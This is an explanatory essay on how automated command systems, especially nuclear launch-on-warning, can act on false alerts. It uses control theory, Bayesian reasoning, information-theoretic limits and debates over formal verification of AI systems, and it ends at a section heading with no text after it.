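# Automated command systems that act on alerts they cannot check

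## How a command system can act on a false picture of the world

An automated command system is a set of sensors, computers, communication lines and people that turns information about the world into orders. Examples include aircraft flight controls, air defence batteries, spacecraft, trading programs and the networks that govern nuclear weapons. Most such systems act repeatedly and can detect what each action did. Some, though, have to respond to an alert (a machine's report that it has detected an event requiring a response) before anything outside the system can show whether the alert is true. The most serious case is nuclear warning, where satellites and radars may report an attack and a government may then have minutes to decide whether to fire back, before any warhead has exploded.

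A command system that cannot check its alerts acts on its internal picture of the world, and it can keep acting after that picture has become wrong. This is easier to follow in a system smaller than a missile field.

### From sensor to result

A gardener might keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees with an electric heater, a thermometer and a small control box. The thermometer is the sensor, and when its reading drops below 20, the box registers an alert that the greenhouse is too cold. The box also stores the latest reading as its world model, the internal picture a controller uses to choose its actions. It applies a rule to this number to decide how much power to send to the heater. As the heater warms the air, the reading and the stored number rise, and the box cuts the power.

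Suppose a control box heats a greenhouse to a target of 20 degrees by sending the heater *k* watts for every degree of shortfall. If the thermometer reads *m*, the power is *k* × (20 − *m*). While the thermometer works, the power falls as the air warms. If the thermometer jams at 12, the box keeps sending 8*k* watts, even when the air has reached 40 degrees. The plants die although the box, the rule and the heater all work correctly. More calculation would not expose the fault, because the jammed reading is the only number the box can compare with its target.

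In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe the American nuclear warning system from open sources, inferring some of its functions because much of it is secret. Satellites look for the heat of rocket exhaust, radars look for objects in flight, and processing units search the incoming data for signs of a missile launch. If the data pass a preset threshold, the system automatically generates an alert and sends it to command centres. The United States also requires detection by two independent kinds of sensor before an alert goes out. Software at the command centres works out trajectories, likely impact points and response options. Only a human authority decides whether to launch, and pre-programmed message systems then carry any order at machine speed.

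### Open and closed loops

Engineers call the working greenhouse a closed loop because information about the result, called feedback, travels back to the controller and changes what it does next. The sensor, line or person that carries the feedback is a feedback channel. IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* defines an open-loop system as one that applies a predetermined input without observing the result. Such a system relies on the world behaving as its designer expected. A toaster on a timer works well enough this way because bread varies little and the designer could guess in advance how long to heat it.

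In the greenhouse with the jammed thermometer, the feedback loop is closed on the wiring diagram and signals travel round it, but they carry no information about the air temperature, so the loop is effectively open. An inspector who checked only that the feedback line existed and was live would pass the system.

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a textbook on feedback control, says that feedback keeps a system on target when conditions change, but can also make the system unstable and carry sensor noise into its behaviour. Both dangers matter in nuclear warning, where sensor noise may look like missiles.

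### How a false picture survives

A false alarm, an alert when the event has not happened, usually begins with a bad reading, but that does not explain why the error lasts. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding hazards in engineered systems, traces a wrong world model to four sources: the feedback is incorrect, the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, the feedback comes late or never, or the design never provided for it. For command systems, it helps to regroup these into three failures, because each needs a different repair.

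One way a command system can act on a false picture of the world is that nothing observes the results of its commands. The handbook singles out controllers that treat their last command as carried out. In its running example, an aircraft's automatic brake may withhold braking after touchdown because it wrongly registers an earlier brake command as having taken effect. Adding a sensor to detect the result fixes this, where one can be built. For ballistic missiles, a sensor would detect the result too late to help, because nobody can recall them after launch. Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental research institute, show that American planners worried about this around 1960. A study for the National Security Council noted that bombers could turn back in flight, and called it doubtful that US doctrine would permit the launch of irrecallable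 missiles on a warning system's data alone.

In another kind of failure, a correct reading arrives but the controller rejects or misinterprets it. If the greenhouse had a second thermometer that read 38, and a rule that discarded any reading far from the stored value, the controller would discard the only reading that could save the plants. The rule is reasonable, since such a reading usually does mean a broken sensor. The brake example is subtler. During anti-skid braking, the wheels can stop turning for an instant. The wheel sensor accurately registers zero speed, and the controller treats the aircraft as stationary while it is still rolling down the runway. Adding more wheel sensors would not help, because they would also read zero. The solution here is to change the rule that connects readings to conclusions.

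The remaining failure is treating a missing signal as a reading. If the thermometer's cable breaks and the box treats the missing signal as zero degrees, it heats at full power with no information about the temperature. The handbook warns about assuming a default value when feedback is missing. In a nuclear command system, a dead line to the capital may mean that a warhead has destroyed the capital or that a switch has failed. A rule that treats silence as evidence of an attack raises an alert even when only a switch has failed. Missile submarines face a form of this problem all the time. As Saltini and colleagues explain, very-low-frequency transmitters send them a continuous one-way broadcast, so a crew that stops hearing it cannot use the same channel to ask why.

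Designers can at least require other evidence of an attack before a loss of communications can trigger a launch. During the Cold War, American presidents gave senior commanders advance authority to launch if the leadership fell silent. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) reports that those instructions covered lost communications or incapacitated leaders only when nuclear strikes by an identified enemy had also been confirmed. Bruce Blair knew the procedures from serving as a launch officer for Minuteman, the US land-based missile, but he later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, and his judgements are those of an advocate.

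### Feedback that escalates

Feedback between two adversaries can push a system away from the truth or the target, rather than pulling it back as in the cases so far. One side sees the other's forces on alert and readies its own. The other side's sensors detect that response as a new alert, and the other side responds in turn.

How strongly each side responds to the other can determine whether a buildup grows or shrinks, even when the sensors are equally good. Suppose each side readies 1.2 times as many missiles as it sees the other ready. Ten missiles become 12, then 14.4, and nearly 21 after four responses. If each side readies only 0.8 times as many, the ten shrink to about four over the same number of responses.

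In the real sequence Blair describes, both sides step up reconnaissance at the start of a crisis, mostly to keep track of events, but an adversary can read this as an update of target lists before a strike. Forces then move to higher readiness, perhaps for defensive reasons, and this looks like preparation to attack. He calls the outcome a self-fulfilling prophecy. Accurate sensors don't prevent it, because every reading may be correct. The other side's missiles, for example, really are on higher alert. The error is in the world model, which represents a response to one's own last move as a sign of hostile intent. Correcting it would require information about why the other side acted, which satellites don't collect.

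### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has exploded. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way, and writers often use the terms interchangeably, although some American commanders reserved "launch under attack" for a launch that waits for confirmation. According to records at the National Security Archive, the capability came from radars built in the early 1960s, which gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, and infrared satellites from the early 1970s, which gave nearly 30. Public remarks by Vladimir Putin in 2018 suggest that Russia has a similar posture, and the US Defense Department reports that China is moving towards one.

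A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Blair described how that time would be used under the American procedure.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that the threat is real |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff contact the president and any advisers they can reach |
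| 9 to 10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president chooses and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Launch crews check the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
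| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has roughly six minutes to decide how to respond. Submarine-launched missiles cut the flight time by half or more, and cruise missiles fired from coastal waters might arrive without warning.

Two points in this timeline are relevant to the greenhouse. First, the radar reading, which independently checks the satellites, arrives after the president has begun hearing options. This seems to conflict with the account by Saltini and colleagues, in which no alert goes out until two kinds of sensor agree, though "alert" may refer to different stages in the two descriptions. In Blair's version, the second sensor can still stop a launch but not the briefing that prepares for one. The second point is harder to address through design. Only an explosion, or its absence, at minute 27 would settle whether the attack is real, and launch on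 warning is by definition the policy of acting before then.

### Why build a system that does not wait

The oldest reason for a command system to act on an alert it cannot check is that warning is short and the targets cannot move. By the early 1970s, officials in Washington expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to threaten American missile silos. The Defense Department expected this by the middle of the decade, and the intelligence agencies expected it somewhat later. If the American missiles were launched before the attack arrived, it would hit empty silos. In 1975, analysts at the RAND Corporation thought this capability was worth having as a deterrent, but they were not persuaded that the United States should commit to using it. They judged that saving land-based missiles did not justify so terrible a decision, and the United States also had missiles at sea.

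Blair worried more about losing the commanders. He estimated that a few dozen warheads aimed at command posts and communication sites could leave the country unable to order retaliation, even though its submarines could survive for months. One response to that fear was to give generals advance authority, which presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan maintained and the Clinton administration withdrew around 1993. Another is to launch before the warheads arrive. A third is fail-deadly design, in which the loss of command or communication leads towards an attack. The Soviet system Perimeter is an example. People often also include the letters that British prime ministers write to submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed, though their contents are secret.

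Launch on warning works badly when it matters most. In 1981 a Pentagon study of an attack by Soviet submarines found that 3.5 minutes would pass between the first missile breaking the surface and the strikes on command and communication systems. No combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time.

The ability to launch on warning also makes deterrence more credible, because deterrence depends on an adversary expecting retaliation. A first strike looks pointless if the missiles it targets might be launched before the warheads land. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, argued in the early 1970s that merely being able to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos risky and unattractive, but he was wary of adopting launch on warning as doctrine. Similarly, under Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive, the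 United States would not rely on irrevocable launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners strongly uncertain about whether it would do so.

On this reasoning, the benefit comes from what the adversary thinks might happen, so a state could gain it without ever intending to launch. But appearing ready to launch requires working systems and procedures, and these create pressure to launch. Blair and his crewmate rehearsed until they could launch within a minute or two of an order, and he quotes Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, on a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair responds to the credibility argument that command posts and forces able to survive a strike deter just as well and let the president wait.

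Papers at the National Security Archive show that objections also came from inside the government. A 1978 Defense Department study accepted that a president could decide in minutes but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". According to a 1969 White House briefing paper, half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, and the coming satellites were expected to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. Over the decades such a system stays in service, that rate could add up to dozens of false alarms. A contractor's study from the same era called the chance of two different warning systems raising matching false alarms infinitesimal. That estimate is sound if the systems fail independently, but it doesn't cover a common-cause failure, in which one fault misleads both.

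### What the evidence can show

Nobody can measure how often launch on warning would go wrong. No machine has ever launched a nuclear weapon in response to an alert, and only a few serious false alarms are known, including the Soviet one of September 1983. All of them ended without a launch, so they provide good evidence about how people caught errors but little about what happens when nobody does. American records are partly open, but Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented.

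Evidence about the kinds of accident missing from the nuclear record has to come from other systems. Spacecraft, aircraft and trading systems act without waiting for a person, and when they fail, investigators can often use recorded data to reconstruct which reading was wrong and how the controller responded to it. These reconstructions can show in detail how a failure happened, but not how often nuclear systems would fail, because nuclear systems differ in design and face an adversary. Inquiries into air defence units that shot down the wrong aircraft are more comparable, since those cases involve crews, alerts and very little time, but they also start from disasters and leave out the occasions when crews judged correctly.

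Unlike an inquiry, an experiment can isolate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. A researcher can give similar people the same alert, change one condition and compare their choices. But the participants know that no city depends on their answer, so they may not choose as they would in a real emergency. Mathematical theory can prove that a controller with certain inputs cannot tell two situations apart, however skilled it is, but cannot show how often those situations arise.

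Tests of AI models let researchers run the same false alert many times and record each run in full. Experts disagree about how directly these tests apply to nuclear command. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, worried more about AI in neighbouring intelligence and planning systems, whose outputs could shape a leader's picture of events without the leader knowing it. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that integration had begun. The US commander's description of AI as central to modernising the system gives their view some support. Their other evidence is a set of partnerships between AI companies and the national laboratories, but these concern research and risk evaluation,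 which are far removed from the warning chain.

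## What theory says a controller can know without feedback

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. An event's odds after the evidence equal its odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the event has happened than if it has not. For a warning system, the rule gives the probability that an attack is under way after an alert, which can be far lower than the quality of the sensor suggests.

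### One alert and two

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system reports once an hour and an attack begins in one hour out of a million. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one out of every thousand hours without an attack. An alert is then 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, times as likely in an hour with an attack as in an hour without one. One alert therefore raises the odds of an attack from one to a million to about one to a thousand, a probability of about 0.1%.

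In a million hours, or about 114 years, the system would face one attack and raise about a thousand false alarms, so nearly every alert would be false. A commander who took "99% detection" to mean a 99% chance of attack would overstate the probability a thousandfold.

If a second sensor of the same quality, whose false alarms are independent of the first one's, also raises an alert in the same hour, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990 and the probability reaches about 50%. Over the same 114 years, the two sensors would raise a false alarm together about once, as often as a real attack occurs.

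The starting probability matters as much as the second sensor does. If analysts in a crisis put the chance of attack at one in a thousand per hour, a single alert raises it to about 50%. They may be right to start with a higher figure, but it comes from the world model, not from any sensor. If the crisis grew because each side misread the other's precautions, the same misreading leads analysts to treat an ordinary false alarm as a 50% chance of attack.

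### The threshold for acting

The probability of attack needed to justify a response depends on how harmful the two possible mistakes are. If *F* is the harm from responding to a false alert, *M* is the extra harm from failing to respond to a real one, and *p* is the probability of attack, responding is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 99% if a false response is 99 times worse.

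In the example, responding to one alert makes sense only if a missed attack is about a thousand times worse than a false response. After two independent alerts, a missed attack only has to be slightly worse.

For launch on warning, it is easy to overstate *M* because firing back does not stop the incoming warheads. *M* covers only what a prompt launch saves compared with a later one, which is the missiles in their silos and perhaps the ability to give the order at all. *F* includes the nuclear war that a launch on a false alarm would start. In 1975, RAND analysts judged that saving land-based missiles did not justify the decision to launch on warning, in effect treating *M* as small compared with *F*. *M* would be larger if a few dozen warheads could prevent commanders from giving orders, as Blair feared.

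The formula gives the value of a response to a particular alert and leaves out any effect the policy has beforehand in deterring an attack. It also includes only two choices, although waiting for another reading may be better than either if the reading will arrive in time.

### When the second sensor shares the first one's faults

The jump from 0.1% to 50% depended on the two sensors failing independently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on proving AI systems safe, states the same condition for redundancy in general. If two components each fail at most once in *n* trials, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in *n*² trials.

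Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a common-cause failure, such as a bug in software that handles both data streams. That failure sets off both sensors in about 100 hours out of a million, and coincidence adds about one more. There is only one attack for those 101 joint false alarms, so the probability that two alerts mean an attack is now only about 1%.

| Share of false alarms from a common fault | Joint false alarms in a million hours | Probability of attack after two alerts |
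|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 33% |
| 1% | 11 | 8% |
| 10% | 101 | 1% |

More sensors do not help if the same fault can trigger them all. Suppose there are a hundred sensors and a tenth of false alarms are shared. The shared fault then triggers every sensor a hundred times for each attack, so even when all of them raise the alert together, the probability of an attack is still about 1%. Adding a sensor that the fault cannot affect does help, which is why the United States pairs infrared satellites with radar, a practice known as dual phenomenology.

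The table also shows that independence is hard to establish from experience. Raising the share of shared faults from zero to 0.1% adds only one joint false alarm in 114 years, yet it cuts the probability of attack from a half to a third. No operating record is long enough to distinguish the two cases. An engineer who claims that matching false alarms are vanishingly unlikely has to argue from the design, by listing what the sensors have in common, and that list may be incomplete.

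### Silence as evidence

The same arithmetic applies to a line that goes dead, because a monitored line is in effect another sensor, with a false-alarm rate equal to its fault rate. Suppose a command post expects a signal from the capital every hour, an attack would cut the line nine times out of ten, and ordinary faults cut it in one quiet hour out of a thousand. Silence is 900 times as likely in an attack as in a quiet hour, so it raises the probability of an attack from one in a million to about 0.09%. If faults cut the line in one quiet hour out of ten, silence would raise the probability only to about nine in a million.

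Silence on a line can be strong evidence of an attack only if a signal would be expected in peacetime. If a line normally carries messages only when there is something to report, and so is quiet in 95% of peaceful hours, an hour of silence is at most 1.05 times as likely during an attack as during peace, which makes it almost no evidence of an attack.

A normal signal from the capital is also evidence. In the example, the signal gets through in one attack out of ten and in nearly every quiet hour, so receiving it cuts the odds of an attack to about a tenth of what they were. A commander who has an alert but still receives the normal signal should put the probability of an attack at about 0.01%.

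The longer a line stays silent, the stronger the evidence of an attack. If repair crews fix nine out of ten faults within an hour, a line that is still dead in the second hour is ten times stronger evidence of an attack than it was in the first, and the probability of an attack rises to about 0.9%. A rule that reacts to the first missed signal acts without this evidence.

If false alerts and line failures were independent, an alert and a dead line together would bring the probability of an attack to about 47%. But a power failure could cause both. If shared causes like this account for a tenth of each kind of fault, the probability falls to about 0.9%. The American instructions that Blair described required confirmed nuclear strikes as well as lost communications, which added evidence that a power failure could not produce.

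### How a filter rejects a true reading

So far the controller has accepted every reading, but many real controllers first decide whether to accept one. The usual tool for tracking a position or speed is the Kalman filter, which predicts the present state from its last estimate and a model of how things move. It then blends the prediction with the new reading, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error.

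Suppose a spacecraft is descending towards a surface. The filter's altitude prediction has a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 50 metres, and the radar's has one of 10 metres. The filter therefore gives the radar reading a weight of 50² ÷ (50² + 10²), or 96%. If the radar reads 100 metres below the prediction, the filter lowers its estimate by 96 metres, and the standard deviation of that estimate falls to just under 10 metres.

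Sensors sometimes produce wild values, so designers add a rejection limit. If the error figures are right, the prediction and the reading should typically differ by √(50² + 10²), or about 51 metres. A three-sigma limit discards any reading more than three times that distance, or 153 metres, from the prediction. As long as the error figures are right, this limit discards only about one good reading in 370.

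Suppose the prediction is wrong by 500 metres, but the filter's expected error is still 50 metres. The radar reads the altitude correctly to within 10 metres. The reading and the prediction differ by about 500 metres, which is far over the limit, so the filter discards the reading. Its next prediction builds on the same wrong estimate, so it discards the next reading as well. A better radar would make this slightly worse, because the limit tightens as the radar's accuracy improves, reaching 150 metres with a perfect radar. In 2023 the software of the ispace lunar lander discarded correct altitude readings, and the craft crashed.

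A filter that has been rejecting readings can eventually accept them again, because it normally raises its expected error each time it goes without one. For a reading 500 metres from its estimate to pass, the expected error would have to grow from 50 metres to about 166. If every step adds an independent 10 metres of uncertainty, that takes 252 steps, or over four minutes at one reading a second, which is longer than a spacecraft near the ground has.

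A large gap between prediction and reading means that either the sensor or the prediction has failed. The rejection rule treats the probability of a failed prediction as zero. Suppose the radar breaks once in 10,000 readings and the prediction goes badly wrong once in 1,000. A large gap is then about ten times as likely to come from the prediction, so the rule usually discards the more accurate number. Designers could calculate these odds in advance and write a rule that accounts for both kinds of failure, but a controller with one sensor and one prediction would still need another source of information to determine which was wrong.

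### What a bit of feedback can buy

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), the physicists Touchette and Lloyd proved an exact limit on how much a controller can gain from its sensors. Their proof uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A tossed fair coin has one bit of entropy until someone sees how it landed, and none afterward. Controlling something means at least narrowing the range of states it might end up in, so control requires reducing entropy.

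Their limit reads:

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

The left side is the entropy that a controller with feedback can remove from a system. Δ*H*(open) is the most entropy that any action could remove without feedback. *I*(*X*;*C*), the mutual information, is the number of bits of information that the controller's internal state *C* contains about the system's state *X*. Each bit the controller gathers therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

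In one example, a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, neither action makes the switch's position any more certain. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the switch whenever the sensor reads 1, so the switch always ends at 0. The sensor has supplied one bit of information, and the controller has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor errs one time in ten, it supplies only 0.53 bits, and the controller removes the same amount of uncertainty.

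Some actions need no sensor. A spring that pushes the switch to 0 from either position removes the whole bit of uncertainty about its position without measuring it. The theorem constrains the controller when the right action depends on a state it has not observed.

Touchette and Lloyd's fuller treatment, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines open-loop control as control in which *I*(*X*;*C*) is zero. The greenhouse box with the jammed thermometer fits this definition because a stuck reading carries no information about the air. The paper also connects the theorem to Bayes' rule. A controller with feedback behaves like one without it, except that it acts on the probabilities revised after the reading.

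More computing power cannot overcome this limit. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, no calculation on a stored reading can increase the information it holds about the world. In the missile example, the probability of attack after two independent alerts is near 50%, so the uncertainty about whether the attack is real is almost one bit, the most a yes-or-no question can have. A faster computer working on the same two alerts would not reduce that uncertainty.

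The bound also has a limitation when the controller's picture of the world is false. Entropy measures how spread out the possible outcomes are, not whether they are good. Suppose the switch's sensor is always wrong, reading 1 for 0 and 0 for 1, and the controller follows its usual rule. The switch now ends at 1, the wrong position, every time. Entropy has still fallen by a full bit, so the controller is optimal by Touchette and Lloyd's measure. Information in their sense is necessary for good control, but a controller also needs the right rule for interpreting it.

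*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates the bound for a single action by the controller. Systems that need repeated steering also raise the question of how fast the information has to arrive.

### How fast feedback must arrive

In an unstable system, small errors grow by themselves. Touchette and Lloyd simulated one such system, a simple equation whose output jumps about chaotically. They switched on a feedback controller at step 50, and the output settled near a chosen value. When they switched the controller off at step 150, the output immediately became chaotic again, despite having been under control for a hundred steps.

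The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep an unstable system under control. Suppose a quantity doubles its distance from the target at every step unless the controller corrects it. If the controller knows the quantity to within one metre, a step later it knows it only to within two. A one-bit message can indicate which half of that range the quantity is in, which brings the uncertainty back to one metre. One bit per step is therefore just enough to stop the uncertainty from growing. With no messages, one metre of uncertainty becomes more than a kilometre after ten steps, whatever rule the controller follows.

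If errors grow by a factor *a* at each step, the controller needs more than log₂ *a* bits per step to bring them down. For a system with several unstable parts, these minimums add up, so factors of 2 and 4 require more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits. Parts whose errors shrink by themselves need none. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) sets out the history of the result. The basic version covers noise-free linear systems with a noiseless digital channel. Tatikonda and Mitter proved more general versions, and Nair and Evans proved one for noisy systems, where the aim is to keep the average squared error bounded. For nonlinear systems there is no single theorem, because holding a system near a point and keeping it within a region become different problems.

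An arms buildup in which each side readies 1.2 times what it sees the other ready grows in the same way. Holding it steady by correcting it at each exchange would take at least 0.26 bits of information per exchange, or about one yes-or-no answer every four exchanges. A hotline or a satellite link could carry millions of times that much, so capacity is not what makes crises hard to control. The information has to be about the right thing, such as why the other side moved, and has to arrive before the next move, and a dead line or a jammed sensor provides none.

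### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Even with a good channel, a controller can misread the record of its own behaviour. In *Shaking the foundations*, a report from the AI company DeepMind, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) worked out how this happens in sequence models, programs such as language models that learn from recorded sequences to predict what comes next.

The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records don't show what the expert knew, but the model correctly learns from them that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

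Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 1. It has learned that the opened box contains the prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was only because the expert already knew, so the model's random choice isn't evidence.

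They then gave a model a harder task, with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The failure divides the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But the model also counts its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by six. Together these double the odds, so the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%. Five failures in a row would raise it to 89%.

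Ortega and colleagues published three runs of twenty rounds each. In one, the model chose the same wrong machine nineteen times and won five times. In another it settled on a different wrong machine, and in the third it happened to find the best one. Three runs can only illustrate the problem, but the arithmetic explains them.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts its link to whatever would normally have caused it. The model therefore doesn't count its own choice as evidence about the hidden state and uses only the result. Opening box 1 then leaves the probability at 50% until the lid comes up. In the slot-machine task, all three runs with this correction settled mostly on the best machine. Ortega and colleagues mention that the brain similarly sends a copy of each movement command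 to the senses, which some neuroscientists think is why people can't tickle themselves.

To train a model to do this, Ortega and colleagues let it act, have an expert reveal what he or she would have done in the same position, and adjust the model towards the expert's choice. The expert must be available during training and know the hidden facts. Recordings alone are not enough, because once the model takes a different action from the recorded one, nobody knows what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues leave that case as an open problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) proposes a method that might be less demanding. The model would first learn the structure of a task from recordings, which takes a lot of data. A smaller amount of further training on the correct distribution of actions would then remove the delusion.

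The problem disappears if the model has all the information the expert had, and it shrinks when observations reveal the hidden facts quickly. A command system waiting on an unconfirmed alert has neither advantage. Suppose an analysis program was trained on records in which commanders raised readiness mainly after receiving secret intelligence. High readiness predicts a threat in those records. If the program then recommends raising readiness, and later takes in the new readiness level as data, it will infer intelligence that does not exist. Correcting this error would require a log of which changes the program had caused, including those made by officers who followed its advice.

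### What a proof can and cannot cover

One response to failures like these is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a controller's rules will not cause them. It has a good record in software, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to AI systems that act in the world. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not, assuming the world behaves as the model describes.

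A guarantee about a controller applies only when the assumptions behind it are true. An engineer could prove that a greenhouse controller never lets the air go above 25 degrees, assuming the thermometer is accurate to within one degree. If the thermometer jams, the proof is still valid, but it no longer describes the real greenhouse, which can overheat and kill the plants.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems, because testers can miss failures that an adversary or an unusual situation would bring out. As an example of what theory can add, they say that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later brought failures below 0.4% a decade. To those who doubt that anyone can model the world well enough, they reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI capable of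 carrying out complicated plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit.

The last of these is the strongest, because people can check an assumption once it is written down. Their treatment of uncertainty shows how much checking is needed. If the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proven guarantee over *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at one in 10,000, that minimum is 90% over a thousand steps and 37% over ten thousand. The proof does not provide ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world.

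Critics have focused on this gap. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, said of the problem the three-part scheme is meant to solve that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a stricter view from safety engineering, that nobody can assure the accuracy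 of a model built by machine-learned perception.

Defenders reply that the critics have picked the hardest targets. One commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose modest proofs, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make listed pathogens. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote their paper, argued in reply to Dickson that engineers can design systems from the start to be easy to verify, and that the underlying physics is known. Another commenter accepted that proofs can protect a program from attack, but not that they can show the program is harmless to everything else. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database would require describing the bug first.

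Much of this disagreement is about how much of the world a proof has to describe. An engineer could plausibly prove that missile-warning software never issues an alert unless infrared and radar data both pass their thresholds. But no proof about the software can show that missiles are coming when the data pass both thresholds, because such a proof covers only the software and its inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold while the system runs, and that switch to a backup if they do not. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That is a fair objection to anyone who promises certainty, but not to a conditional guarantee, where the monitor checks whether the conditions hold. However, a monitor needs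 its own feedback channel, and it can detect a failed assumption only if the failure affects its readings.

### Checking the model against the world

Validating world models matters more now that developers use learned models in place of engineered simulators. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) looks at models that developers use to test driving software. These models generate video of how a road scene would change as a car drives through it. An engineer can check a conventional simulator against physics, but a generated future has no recording to compare it with.

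The weak point is the training data. The models learn from logs of human driving, so they have seen what follows the things drivers usually do. Software under test may swerve or brake in ways that drivers almost never do, and there the model's answer is a guess. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence:

- At level 0 the video looks realistic, which on its own supports no conclusion about safety.
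- At level 1 the scene changes when the car's actions change.
- At level 2 the developers declare the conditions and the length of time over which the model is valid, and the model refuses tests outside them.
- At level 3 they can tell whether a failure came from the model or from the driving software.
- At level 4 they have measured that good results in the model go with good results on the road.

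Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels of the ladder on two driving models, Vista and Epona. The model that produced more realistic-looking video followed the car's actions less well. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result shows that realistic video is no substitute for checking how a model responds to actions. The researchers say the ladder itself still needs testing, and that reliable general methods for detecting unfamiliar conditions do not yet exist.

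*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to carry a guarantee from a model into the real world. It uses a verified safety layer, or shield, that overrides a robot's risky movements. In 18 indoor runs, the shielded robot had no collisions. Without the shield, it collided in 28% of runs and succeeded at its task just as often as with it. Having no collisions in 18 runs is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. The guarantee holds only while the safety sensors are properly calibrated, so a jammed sensor would defeat it.

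*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) puts a probabilistic bound on the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. The bound is useful to an engineer who designs with the simple model, but it does not cover the difference between the simulator and the world it represents.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a probabilistic safety guarantee that does not depend on the quality of the simulation. Simulation quality only affects how much data the method needs from real operation. Each update to the control policy has to pass a test, and the tests' allowances for error shrink so that their sum stays within a fixed limit. For example, if the allowances start at 2.5% and halve with each update, they never add up to more than 5%.

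Engineers can count a missile warning system's false alarms over years of service, and test launches show whether its satellites detect a rocket's exhaust. But nobody has data from a mass nuclear attack, with its decoys, jamming and failing communication lines, so any world model of one has to extrapolate from other conditions.

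## False missile warnings and what exposed them

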